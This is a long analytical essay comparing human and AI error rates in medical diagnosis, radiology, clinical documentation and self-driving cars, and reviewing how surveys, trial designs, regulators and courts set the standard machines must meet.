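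### How researchers count physicians' mistakes

In a record review, physicians read patients' files and look for missed chances to make the right diagnosis in time. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* describes a review of 2,057 consultations at 21 English general practices. The reviewers agreed that a missed opportunity was at least possible in 4.3% of the consultations. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found errors in the care of 52 of 347 patients (15%) at five Swiss hospitals. The rates differ partly because a hospital stay gives physicians more chances to err than a single consultation does.

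Reviewers often disagree about what counts as an error. The two Swiss reviewers, working independently, both found an error in 18 patients and disagreed about another 48, which they settled by discussion. The error rate would be 5% counting only the 18 and 19% counting all 66. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43, lower than for either team that coded the shopping-mall memories. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* notes that low agreement is usual in such reviews, partly because files leave out details of the situation and reviewers judge it in hindsight.

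The best-known estimate of diagnostic error in outpatient care comes from Hardeep Singh and colleagues, who calculated in 2014 that it affects 5.08% of American adults a year, or about 12 million people. They combined three earlier studies. Two used software to search for suspicious patterns, such as an unexpected return visit or an abnormal result that nobody had followed up, and the third examined consecutive cases of lung cancer. Reviewers confirmed the errors by reading patients' records. The method misses errors that leave no such pattern, and it uses two cancers to represent all serious chronic diseases. Singh's group thought about half of the errors could be harmful. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* repeats the estimate as nearly half "causing serious harm", which is a much stronger claim.

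Autopsies can reveal diseases that nobody suspected, but only in patients who died. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* (van den Tweel and Wittekind, 2015) cites an estimate that an American hospital would find a missed major diagnosis in 8.4% of autopsies if it examined everyone who died, and in 24.4% if it examined only 5%. The rate rises when fewer patients are examined because physicians tend to request autopsies in puzzling cases. In 4.1% to 6.7% of autopsies, the right diagnosis might have changed the treatment and helped the patient survive. Hospitals examined about half of the patients who died around 1960, and now examine a tenth or less. Pathologists also make mistakes, but van den Tweel and Wittekind found no studies of how often.

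In radiology, a second physician can read the same scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites average error rates of 3% to 5% in daily work and about 30% in retrospective studies. The same radiologists could have both error rates. If they miss 30% of abnormalities, and one scan in eight shows an abnormality, they err on about 4% of all scans. Hindsight widens the gap further. Reviewers of old mammograms from women later found to have breast cancer saw signs of it in 41% when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

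Many disagreements between radiologists also make no difference to the patient's care. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* reports that, in pooled studies, second readers disagreed with 7.7% of reports, but only 2.4% of reports had a discrepancy that affected treatment. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* describes studies of injured patients in which 26% to 37% of readings conflicted, though in one of these studies the second reading changed care for only 2.3% of patients. The first reader's experience also matters. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 reports by trainees, and 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy serious enough to change treatment.

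### How much harm misdiagnosis does

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery et al., 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis. The researchers began with individual diseases, such as stroke. About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and clinical studies suggest that physicians initially miss 17.5% of strokes, or about 166,000. An estimated 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, suffer serious harm after a missed diagnosis. The researchers repeated this calculation for 14 other diseases and applied average error rates to the remaining vascular diseases, infections and cancers, which gave 603,000 people seriously harmed. These three categories account for 75.8% of serious harm in clinical studies, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

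In the same journal, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) questioned the harm rates in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* Studies of missed strokes or heart attacks rarely record what happened to the patients, so Newman-Toker's group started from a general estimate that 30.8% of diagnostic errors cause death or permanent disability and adjusted it for each disease. That estimate comes from 374 cases of harm among 1,216 errors in five studies. Two of these were surveys that asked physicians to recall an error, and people are more likely to remember errors that caused serious harm. Two others selected records that showed signs of trouble. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer the Newman-Toker group's more cautious calculation, which counts only the main diagnosis of each hospital stay and gives 549,000 serious harms. They also say that errors "contributed to" these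 harms, because a patient might have died even with a prompt diagnosis.

A related 2022 report, also led by Newman-Toker, estimated that misdiagnosis in emergency departments causes 250,000 deaths a year. It met much fiercer criticism. ACEP Now's *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023) objects that the report extrapolated from small studies in Spain, Switzerland and Canada, and took its death rate from a single death in the Canadian study. By its calculation, an honest range would be 6,500 to 1.4 million. In Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the report's authors answer that two independent studies and autopsy evidence support their rate. The critics are right that one death cannot support a national total. The later estimate of 795,000 does not use that death rate, but its authors cite the emergency report as corroboration,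 and that corroboration is weak.

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| English general practice consultations with a missed opportunity | 4.3% |
| Swiss hospital patients with at least one diagnostic error | 15% |
| American autopsies with a missed major diagnosis | 8.4–24.4% |
| Scan reports that a second reader disputed | 7.7% |
| Scan reports with a discrepancy that affected treatment | 2.4% |
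| Americans with a dangerous disease that physicians missed at first | 11.1% |
| American health visits that led to death or permanent disability through misdiagnosis | under 0.1% |

The last two rows come from the same calculation by Newman-Toker and colleagues, and even the 11.1% is an average across dangerous diseases with very different miss rates. Physicians miss about 1.5% of heart attacks and 62% of spinal abscesses. A program that missed 5% of heart attacks would be well below the average but would still miss more than three times as many heart attacks as physicians do. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, so a program that declared every patient ill would have a miss rate of zero. Newman-Toker and colleagues report that experts generally consider a miss rate of up to 0.5% or 1% tolerable for dangerous diseases, less than a tenth of the actual rate.

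### Diagnosis from written cases

The simplest way to compare physicians with AI is to give both the same written cases. In 2025 Hirotaka Takita and colleagues pooled 83 such studies, most of them on GPT-4 or older models. The models made the right diagnosis 52% of the time. Non-expert physicians did better by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and experts did better by 15.8 points. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough*, points out that patients cannot safely rely on the average, because a model at a trainee's level can still write like a specialist. Patients usually know when a physician is a supervised trainee.

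Microsoft got a very different result the same year. Its researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises in which a physician or program started with a short description, asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. A system that had OpenAI's o3 model simulate a panel of doctors was right in 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when configured for maximum accuracy. Twenty-one experienced physicians were right in 20% of cases on average.

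The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them consult search engines, reference books, colleagues or AI. In practice, a generalist would look things up and probably refer such a patient to a specialist. The journal also publishes these cases because they are unusual. The fourfold difference is therefore good evidence that the system outperformed unaided generalists on rare diseases, but weak evidence of how they would compare in a clinic where most patients have something common or nothing serious.

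Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians on the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians received the information available at each stage, and other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing whether they came from the model or a physician. With only the sparse notes from a patient's arrival, the model was right or very close about two-thirds of the time and the physicians about half. This is stronger evidence than the journal cases because nobody chose the patients for being puzzling. But the physicians worked from text alone, while a physician in the department can also see how ill a patient looks.

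Medical professionals outscored AI models on MedGuard, a 2026 test of privacy, fairness, truthfulness and resistance to misleading instructions. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that five professionals answered 200 of the 1,000 questions and were compared with four models. The gaps were largest in fairness and resistance to manipulation. All 16 models tested did better on medical knowledge than on MedGuard, which may be why they look so strong in tests of diagnosis.

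MedGuard's fairness test is hard to interpret. The researchers changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and counted a model as fair if its prediction of death or cost stayed the same. A useless model that predicted the same risk for every patient would pass. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, which is alarming. For sex, however, a changed prediction is not always a mistake, because women live longer than men on average.

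### Errors in medical documents

Physicians spend much of their time writing, and many now have AI draft their notes. In 2025, Christopher Williams and colleagues compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a physician and one by a GPT-4 model. Physicians who did not know which was which rated the two sets about the same in overall quality.

| | Physician | AI |
|---|---|---|
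| Errors per summary | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Potential harm of an average error (0 to 7) | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Potential harm of a whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The AI made 60% more errors than the physicians, but its individual errors were no worse, so average severity alone would make the two seem equally safe. All the harm scores were low and the model is now old, so the more lasting result is the physicians' figures, which show an average of almost two errors per discharge summary.

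Published human and AI figures for visit notes are less directly comparable. In 2025, Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI notes based on 450 consultations. They found invented content in 191 sentences (1.47%), or about two for every five notes, and judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect care if uncorrected. The models also left out 3.45% of what was said in the consultations, but most of those omissions were minor.

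The closest comparable human figure comes from a 2020 American survey, before AI scribes were common. Of nearly 23,000 patients who had read their notes in the previous year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious. This is not an error rate per note, because some patients had read many notes. Patients can also spot a wrong medication more easily than a wrong interpretation of a scan. For a fair comparison, clinicians would need to check physicians' notes sentence by sentence against recordings of the visits, as Asgari's group did with AI.

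### What "no worse" means in a trial

Medical AI raises three separate questions: whether it could replace a physician, whether a physician should use it, and whether someone with no physician should consult it. Tests on written cases mostly address the first. Most trials compare physicians who use AI with physicians who don't, which is the comparison a hospital needs before buying it. The results of these trials can't be predicted from the AI's score when tested alone, because a physician may ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

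AI may also be worth using if it is only as accurate as existing practice but faster or cheaper. No trial can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall from existing practice they will accept. Suppose physicians are known to miss 10% of cases and the margin is two percentage points. The AI passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its miss rate, the range of rates that fit the data, is below 12%.

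A program that misses 10.5% of cases, with an interval from 9.3% to 11.7%, therefore passes, although it is probably slightly worse than physicians. A program that misses 9%, with an interval from 5.5% to 12.5%, is probably better than physicians but fails because the trial was too small to rule out a shortfall larger than the rule allows. If both groups are measured in the trial, the same rule applies to the difference between their miss rates. The trial would then need about 3,500 patients with the disease in each group to give a program as accurate as physicians an 80% chance of passing.

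A trial that only finds no significant difference shows much less. In a study at Northwestern University in Chicago, for example, a model drafted X-ray reports for radiologists to correct. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports that the model made documentation 15.5% more efficient "with no decrease in clinical accuracy". Reviewers compared accuracy on 800 reports. If half were written with the model and half without, and 4% of each half had errors, the data would still be consistent with the model raising the error rate by 2.7 percentage points, to 6.7%. The time saved is well established, but a hospital that would not accept such an increase needs a larger test.

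### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest trial so far is MASAI, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in the AI group, a program scored each image from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

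The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Reviewers therefore didn't have to decide who made a mistake, though some of these cancers may have been too small for anyone to see at the screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
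| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end fell just below 1.20, the limit set by the researchers' 20% margin, so the trial showed that AI support is not much worse by this measure. It has not yet shown that AI support prevents interval cancers. AusDoc's headline figure of a 12% cut is the best single estimate, but the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

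Sensitivity improved significantly. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase in detection that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. They also imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any harm. Treating those women would be a harm caused by using AI, even though detecting their cancers raises sensitivity.

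Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35, so the margin meant the researchers were willing to risk up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for the benefits of AI, including 44% less reading work for radiologists. A much stricter margin would have been hard to test because fewer than one in 100 of these women had cancer. To get 3,500 cancers in each group, as in the earlier example, a trial would need over a million women.

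The result also depends on its human baseline. In many countries only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and there the same program might bring a larger improvement but save less work. MASAI did not test whether the program could work alone, since at least one radiologist read every image.

### Draft reports and advice during visits

In November 2026, the radiology AI company Aidoc released results for First Read, a program that interprets CT scans and chest X-rays and drafts the whole report for a radiologist to finish. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 cases, in which independent specialists checked reports without knowing which radiologists had used the program. According to Yesil's *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (2026), reports written with First Read had 45% fewer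 clinically significant discrepancies for CT scans and 31% fewer for chest X-rays.

These are relative reductions, and their importance depends on the starting rate. If 2.4% of CT reports normally had such a discrepancy, as in the pooled studies of second readings, a 45% reduction would lower the rate to 1.3%, so 11 fewer patients in every 1,000 would have one in their report. Blind checking stops reviewers from favouring either group, but it can't correct for a difference in how hard the cases were. Yesil adds that fewer errors in reports do not guarantee that patients recover better or get treatment sooner. The study is still more useful to a hospital than another comparison of AI with radiologists, because it measures errors in the report that the patient's physician will read.

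In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a program that read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with the program and some without, and independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666. Clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The companies estimated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

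Patients' own reports were less clear. About 3.8% of the AI group later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so this measure would detect only a large benefit. The reviewers also judged the visits from written records, so if the AI prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, their care could have looked better than it was. Still, random differences between clinicians are unlikely to explain a consistent improvement over so many visits, and the study is good evidence that AI can help working clinicians even when it makes mistakes.

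The Kenyan patients all saw a clinician. For people who can't, a chatbot should be compared with whatever they would otherwise do, not with clinicians' error rate. Andrew Bean and colleagues made this comparison in Britain with 1,298 members of the public, who read descriptions of medical problems and were asked to name a likely condition and decide where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest, the control group, used any source they would normally use at home. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used them did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than the control group.

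The trouble arose partly because people left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the 60-point gap came from the conversation, not from a lack of medical knowledge, so a higher score on written cases would not necessarily close it. The result also doesn't cover people who have neither internet access nor anyone to ask, for whom even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement.

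### How standards can slip

A single non-inferiority trial limits how much worse care can get, but a series of them may not, a problem statisticians call biocreep. Suppose physicians miss 10% of cases, and a program that misses 11% passes a trial with a margin of two points. With 3,500 patients in each group, a program one point worse than physicians has about a 28% chance of passing. If the hospital adopts it, the next program needs to be no more than two points worse than 11%. Five steps of one point each would raise the miss rate from 10% to 15%, even though every program had passed its trial.

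A relative margin compounds when each new screening system is compared with the previous one. If three successive systems each raised the interval cancer rate by 20%, the limit in MASAI, the rate would rise by a factor of $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$, from 1.76 to about 3.04 per 1,000 women. This is very unlikely in large trials, because a system exactly at the limit has only a 2.5% chance of passing each one. Systems with smaller increases are more likely to pass, especially if many companies run trials and hospitals choose the cheapest program that passes.

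The human baseline can also fall. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. Physicians working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the physicians did lose some skill, a later AI program could match them while finding fewer growths than they used to find on their own.

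Regulators can prevent both kinds of slippage by fixing the reference point. They could require each new program to stay within the margin of the original physicians' results, or of the best system so far, rather than just the program it replaces. Patients and scanners change over the years, so comparing new results with an old percentage is not enough. Hospitals would need to keep a set of past cases with known outcomes that developers cannot access, and test every new program on it alongside the current trial.

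## What the public and the law demand of machines

In surveys, people usually want machines to be much safer than the humans they would replace. Courts and legislators, by contrast, tend to compare a driver, doctor or expert witness with a careful member of the same group, and pay less attention to how often the average member makes mistakes.

### How many times safer

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China. Few people have a considered answer to how many times safer than a human a car should be, so the researchers worked it out indirectly:

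1. Respondents said whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged driverless cars and others judged human-driven ones.
2. For each type of car, the researchers fitted a curve in which acceptance falls by a fixed amount every time the risk is ten times higher.
3. They then compared the levels of risk at which the two types of car were equally acceptable.

By this method, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped the risk from driverless cars would be much lower still, at about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

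The first figure may sound like strong hostility to driverless cars, but a small difference in attitude can produce it. Suppose that acceptance falls by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in risk, and that 13 points fewer people accept a driverless car than a human-driven one at the same risk. The driverless car then has to be safer by a factor of

$$10^{13/20} \approx 4.5.$$

If acceptance fell by 40 points instead of 20, the same 13-point gap would give a factor of only 2.1. The factor therefore depends on how sensitive people are to risk as well as how they feel about driverless cars.

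Waymo's cars roughly meet the lower demand. Their rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times lower than the human rate, or 3.8 times lower without correcting for unreported crashes. They do not meet the higher demand, since even their rate of serious-injury crashes is only about 20 times lower.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan argue in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021) that people demand so much safety from self-driving cars partly because they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will see a self-driving car that is 20% safer than average as 60% more dangerous than their own driving. The car would have to halve the average crash rate to seem as safe as they are.

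Many drivers believe they are safer than most others. In 1981 Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. He found that 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes considered themselves safer than the median driver, though at most half of each group could be right.

But most drivers can be safer than average if the average is a mean. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the mean is two crashes, and nine of the ten drivers do better. Crash rates per mile are means, and drunk and reckless drivers raise them. A sober, attentive driver may therefore be right to think that a car with the average crash rate would be more dangerous than their own driving. Overconfidence can explain only part of the demand for safer machines. It is also less relevant to taxis, whose passengers are choosing between a machine and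 someone else's driving.

### Trust after a mistake

People can also lose trust in a machine by watching it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in most of the studies meant their own. One task was to predict from business students' applications how well they would do. Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model had done, some saw how well the human had done, and others saw both or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the humans and some participants had just watched it do better.

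Later experiments partly support this. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol (2017) found that people relied about equally on advice from a computer and from a person, but bad advice reduced their reliance on the computer more. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) likewise found no difference in reliance on human and computer advisers that were new to participants. A difference appeared after participants saw the advisers make mistakes, and disappeared when the advisers showed that they could learn.

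Other researchers have found the opposite preference. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

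$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. These participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the result is compatible with Dietvorst's.

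People also distrust machines for reasons other than their mistakes. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from a computer than from a human provider, even when told that both were equally accurate. They suggest that patients expect a computer to overlook what is unusual about them. Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, which a passenger in a robotaxi can't do.

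If people lose trust mainly through seeing errors, publicity matters as much as the error rate. In a blog post, O'Malley (2026) describes how a photograph of a collision between a Waymo and a motorbike in London spread online in June 2026, and many people took it as proof that driverless cars are dangerous. These reactions don't represent the public, but they show how much attention a single crash can get. A chatbot's mistakes are often harder to notice, which may be why people can distrust driverless cars and still accept a chatbot's confident answer without checking it.

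### Slotkin's case against the double standard

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that this distrust leads to deaths. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) begins with a power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco shortly before Christmas 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff first, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Videos showed groups of cars stuck at dark intersections, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin writes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and those deaths did not make the news.

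Slotkin concludes that being safe and feeling safe are separate problems. People compare a new technology with an idealised version of themselves, so better crash statistics alone do not win their trust. Slow adoption of driverless cars then leaves people relying on human drivers, who crash more often. Slotkin suggests that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of American lives a year, perhaps rivalling the effect of seat belts.

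That is a reasonable estimate of the long-term benefit, but not of the harm from distrust today. The figure of 115 deaths a day is slightly out of date; at the 2025 death rate, with Americans driving about 3.3 trillion miles a year, it is closer to 100, or about 36,000 a year. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths on the miles they drove, which their record does not yet prove, they would have to do about 70% of all American driving to save 20,000 lives a year. No company could put that many cars on the road soon, even if everybody trusted them. At a tenth of all driving, they would save about 2,900 lives a year.

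Nobody was hurt during the power cut, but the cars blocked traffic in an emergency. Crash statistics do not include that kind of failure, so the supervisor had good reason to ask about it.

In The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, the Israeli scientist and former general Isaac Ben-Israel extends the argument to all AI. He writes that societies accepted cars although they kill people, and that the alternative to AI is usually a human who gets tired, hides mistakes and is sometimes dishonest. He argues that demanding proof of absolute safety therefore means demanding that the technology stop advancing. But few people seem to demand that much. Liu's respondents would tolerate some risk, and so would the officials who write the rules for driverless cars.

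### The careful and competent driver

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

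The forum adopted the rules in two versions. One binds countries where a regulator must approve a car before anyone can sell it, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a technical standard for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, each of which must decide whether to write it into its own law. Waymo's American taxis therefore do not have to meet the UN standard unless American regulators adopt it.

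Both versions require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Neither sets a maximum crash rate. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must report serious incidents and submit safety data every year.

Under British traffic law, a person's driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Parliament applied the same idea to machines in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act aims to make approved cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those cars. Ministers are free to choose a higher standard.

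In June 2026 the government proposed not to. Its reasons appear in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft safety principles. The choice goes back to a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on legal reform, which had considered three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
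- safer overall than the average human driver

The three standards differ in kind as well as in strictness. The careful-driver standard concerns conduct, so a car could fail it without hitting anybody. The standard of a driver who is never at fault concerns blame, so a car would meet it as long as others caused all its crashes. Only the average-driver standard concerns crash rates, and a car could meet it even if it occasionally drove in a way that would get a person prosecuted. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use, and the Commissions left the decision to ministers.

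The previous government then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard for driverless cars. Of those who responded, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Several opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that driverless cars could meet the proposed one or that meeting it would reduce collisions.

The current government asked again in 2025. Its account, also published as the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), covers 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine from the insurance industry and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups or universities. These are the views of interested parties, so neither these responses nor the 56% can be treated as a poll of the public.

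Those who wanted a higher standard argued that being careful and competent is not demanding even for people, and that machines can do better. Some pointed out that the public expects far more of railways and airlines than of drivers. Others objected to any human benchmark, because nobody can practically compare a new system with human drivers on a large scale. They would first check whether engineers had designed and tested the car well, then compare crash rates once it had driven enough.

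Supporters of the proposed level replied that it is already above the standard of the average driver, who may be impaired or distracted, and that a stricter rule could delay cars that would save lives. Industry respondents added that nobody has defined "higher than careful and competent". When the department asked what such driving would look like, many answers, such as spotting hazards earlier, resembled ordinary careful driving. A stricter British rule would also require manufacturers to prove more than the UN rules do.

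The lack of a definition is a good objection to both "higher than careful and competent" and "careful and competent". The department concedes that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged, and instead lists behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for automated lane-keeping, which would compare the system with a human who drives well enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

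Ministers also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one, local police data are unreliable in places, and crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. Rejecting a target is sensible for initial approval, but it means the department is assuming that cars which behave carefully in tests will crash less often. Its main evidence is Waymo's American record, which is measured against average drivers, not careful ones.

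The department also held six workshops in three places. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) describes the method as giving people time to learn about the subject and discuss trade-offs. According to the consultation, participants gave the standard moderate support and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They also found its wording ambiguous. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

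A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that a standard higher than "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. It also found that describing the cars' safety features worked better than pointing out human error, which is a problem for campaigners who rely on arguments like Slotkin's. The finding fits research on overconfident drivers, who may not think statistics about human error apply to them. Most drivers probably already consider themselves careful and competent, so a car held to that standard may not seem like an improvement to them.

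ITS UK backed the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (September 2026). The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

### The standard of care in medicine

Medical law also uses a careful human as its reference. In England, since *Bolam* in 1957, a doctor has not been negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the doctor's actions. Since 1997, courts there have been able to reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis. American courts generally ask what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances.

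Following common practice is not always a defence, because a whole profession can fall short of what the law requires. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman of 32 had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40 for it, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State still found her doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Courts rarely go that far in rejecting a profession's usual practice.

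The standard of care applies to each decision, so a doctor's good record with other patients is no defence. Physicians initially miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, and many of those misses are not negligent, because a competent doctor could have made them. Suppose a program missed only 0.5%, but some of those were cases that any doctor would have recognised. The program would easily meet a parity standard based on error rates, yet a doctor who made one of those mistakes could lose a lawsuit.

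For now, courts mostly have to judge the doctor who uses the program. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might do this, using a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give either standard or unusual treatment, and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Participants do not seem to have held the use of AI against the doctor. If AI becomes part of normal practice, doctors could eventually have to justify working without it.

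### Machine evidence and eyewitnesses

American courts screen expert witnesses much more strictly than eyewitnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may give an opinion only if the judge finds that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An eyewitness generally needs only to have seen the event, and the jury decides whether to believe the account.

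In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Constitution does not require a judge to assess the reliability of an eyewitness identification before the jury hears it, unless the police arranged the suggestive situation in which it was made. A woman had told police that a man was breaking into a car outside her building, then pointed from her window at Barion Perry, who was standing next to a police officer. About a month later, she could not pick him out from photographs. The Court relied on cross-examination, defence lawyers and jury instructions to expose mistakes.

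A proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output presented without an expert to the same test as an expert's opinion. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on a program. But as Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a party could instead present the program's output directly, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

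The committee revised the draft in May 2026 after public comments. Under the revision, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. According to the accompanying note, judges should check whether those tests resembled the case and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how a program reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer, although an expert may overcome this with evidence of how the system was trained and how rarely it errs.

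Suppose that a facial recognition program and a passer-by both identify the same man. The prosecution would have to prove that the program was reliable, but could call the passer-by to testify without such proof. The law treats the program like a human expert, who already has to pass the same test. Compared with an eyewitness, though, the program seems to face a double standard, especially since researchers have measured how often eyewitnesses pick the wrong person.

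The committee is mainly concerned that AI output may be unreliable in ways that are hard to detect. It also worries that lawyers cannot cross-examine a program, so it suggests in its note that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. But cross-examination probably exposes lies better than sincere mistakes, and a witness with a false memory is not lying. The chance to cross-examine eyewitnesses is therefore a weak reason to leave their reliability untested. The draft does not specify how low a "low rate of error" must be, or require a comparison with people.

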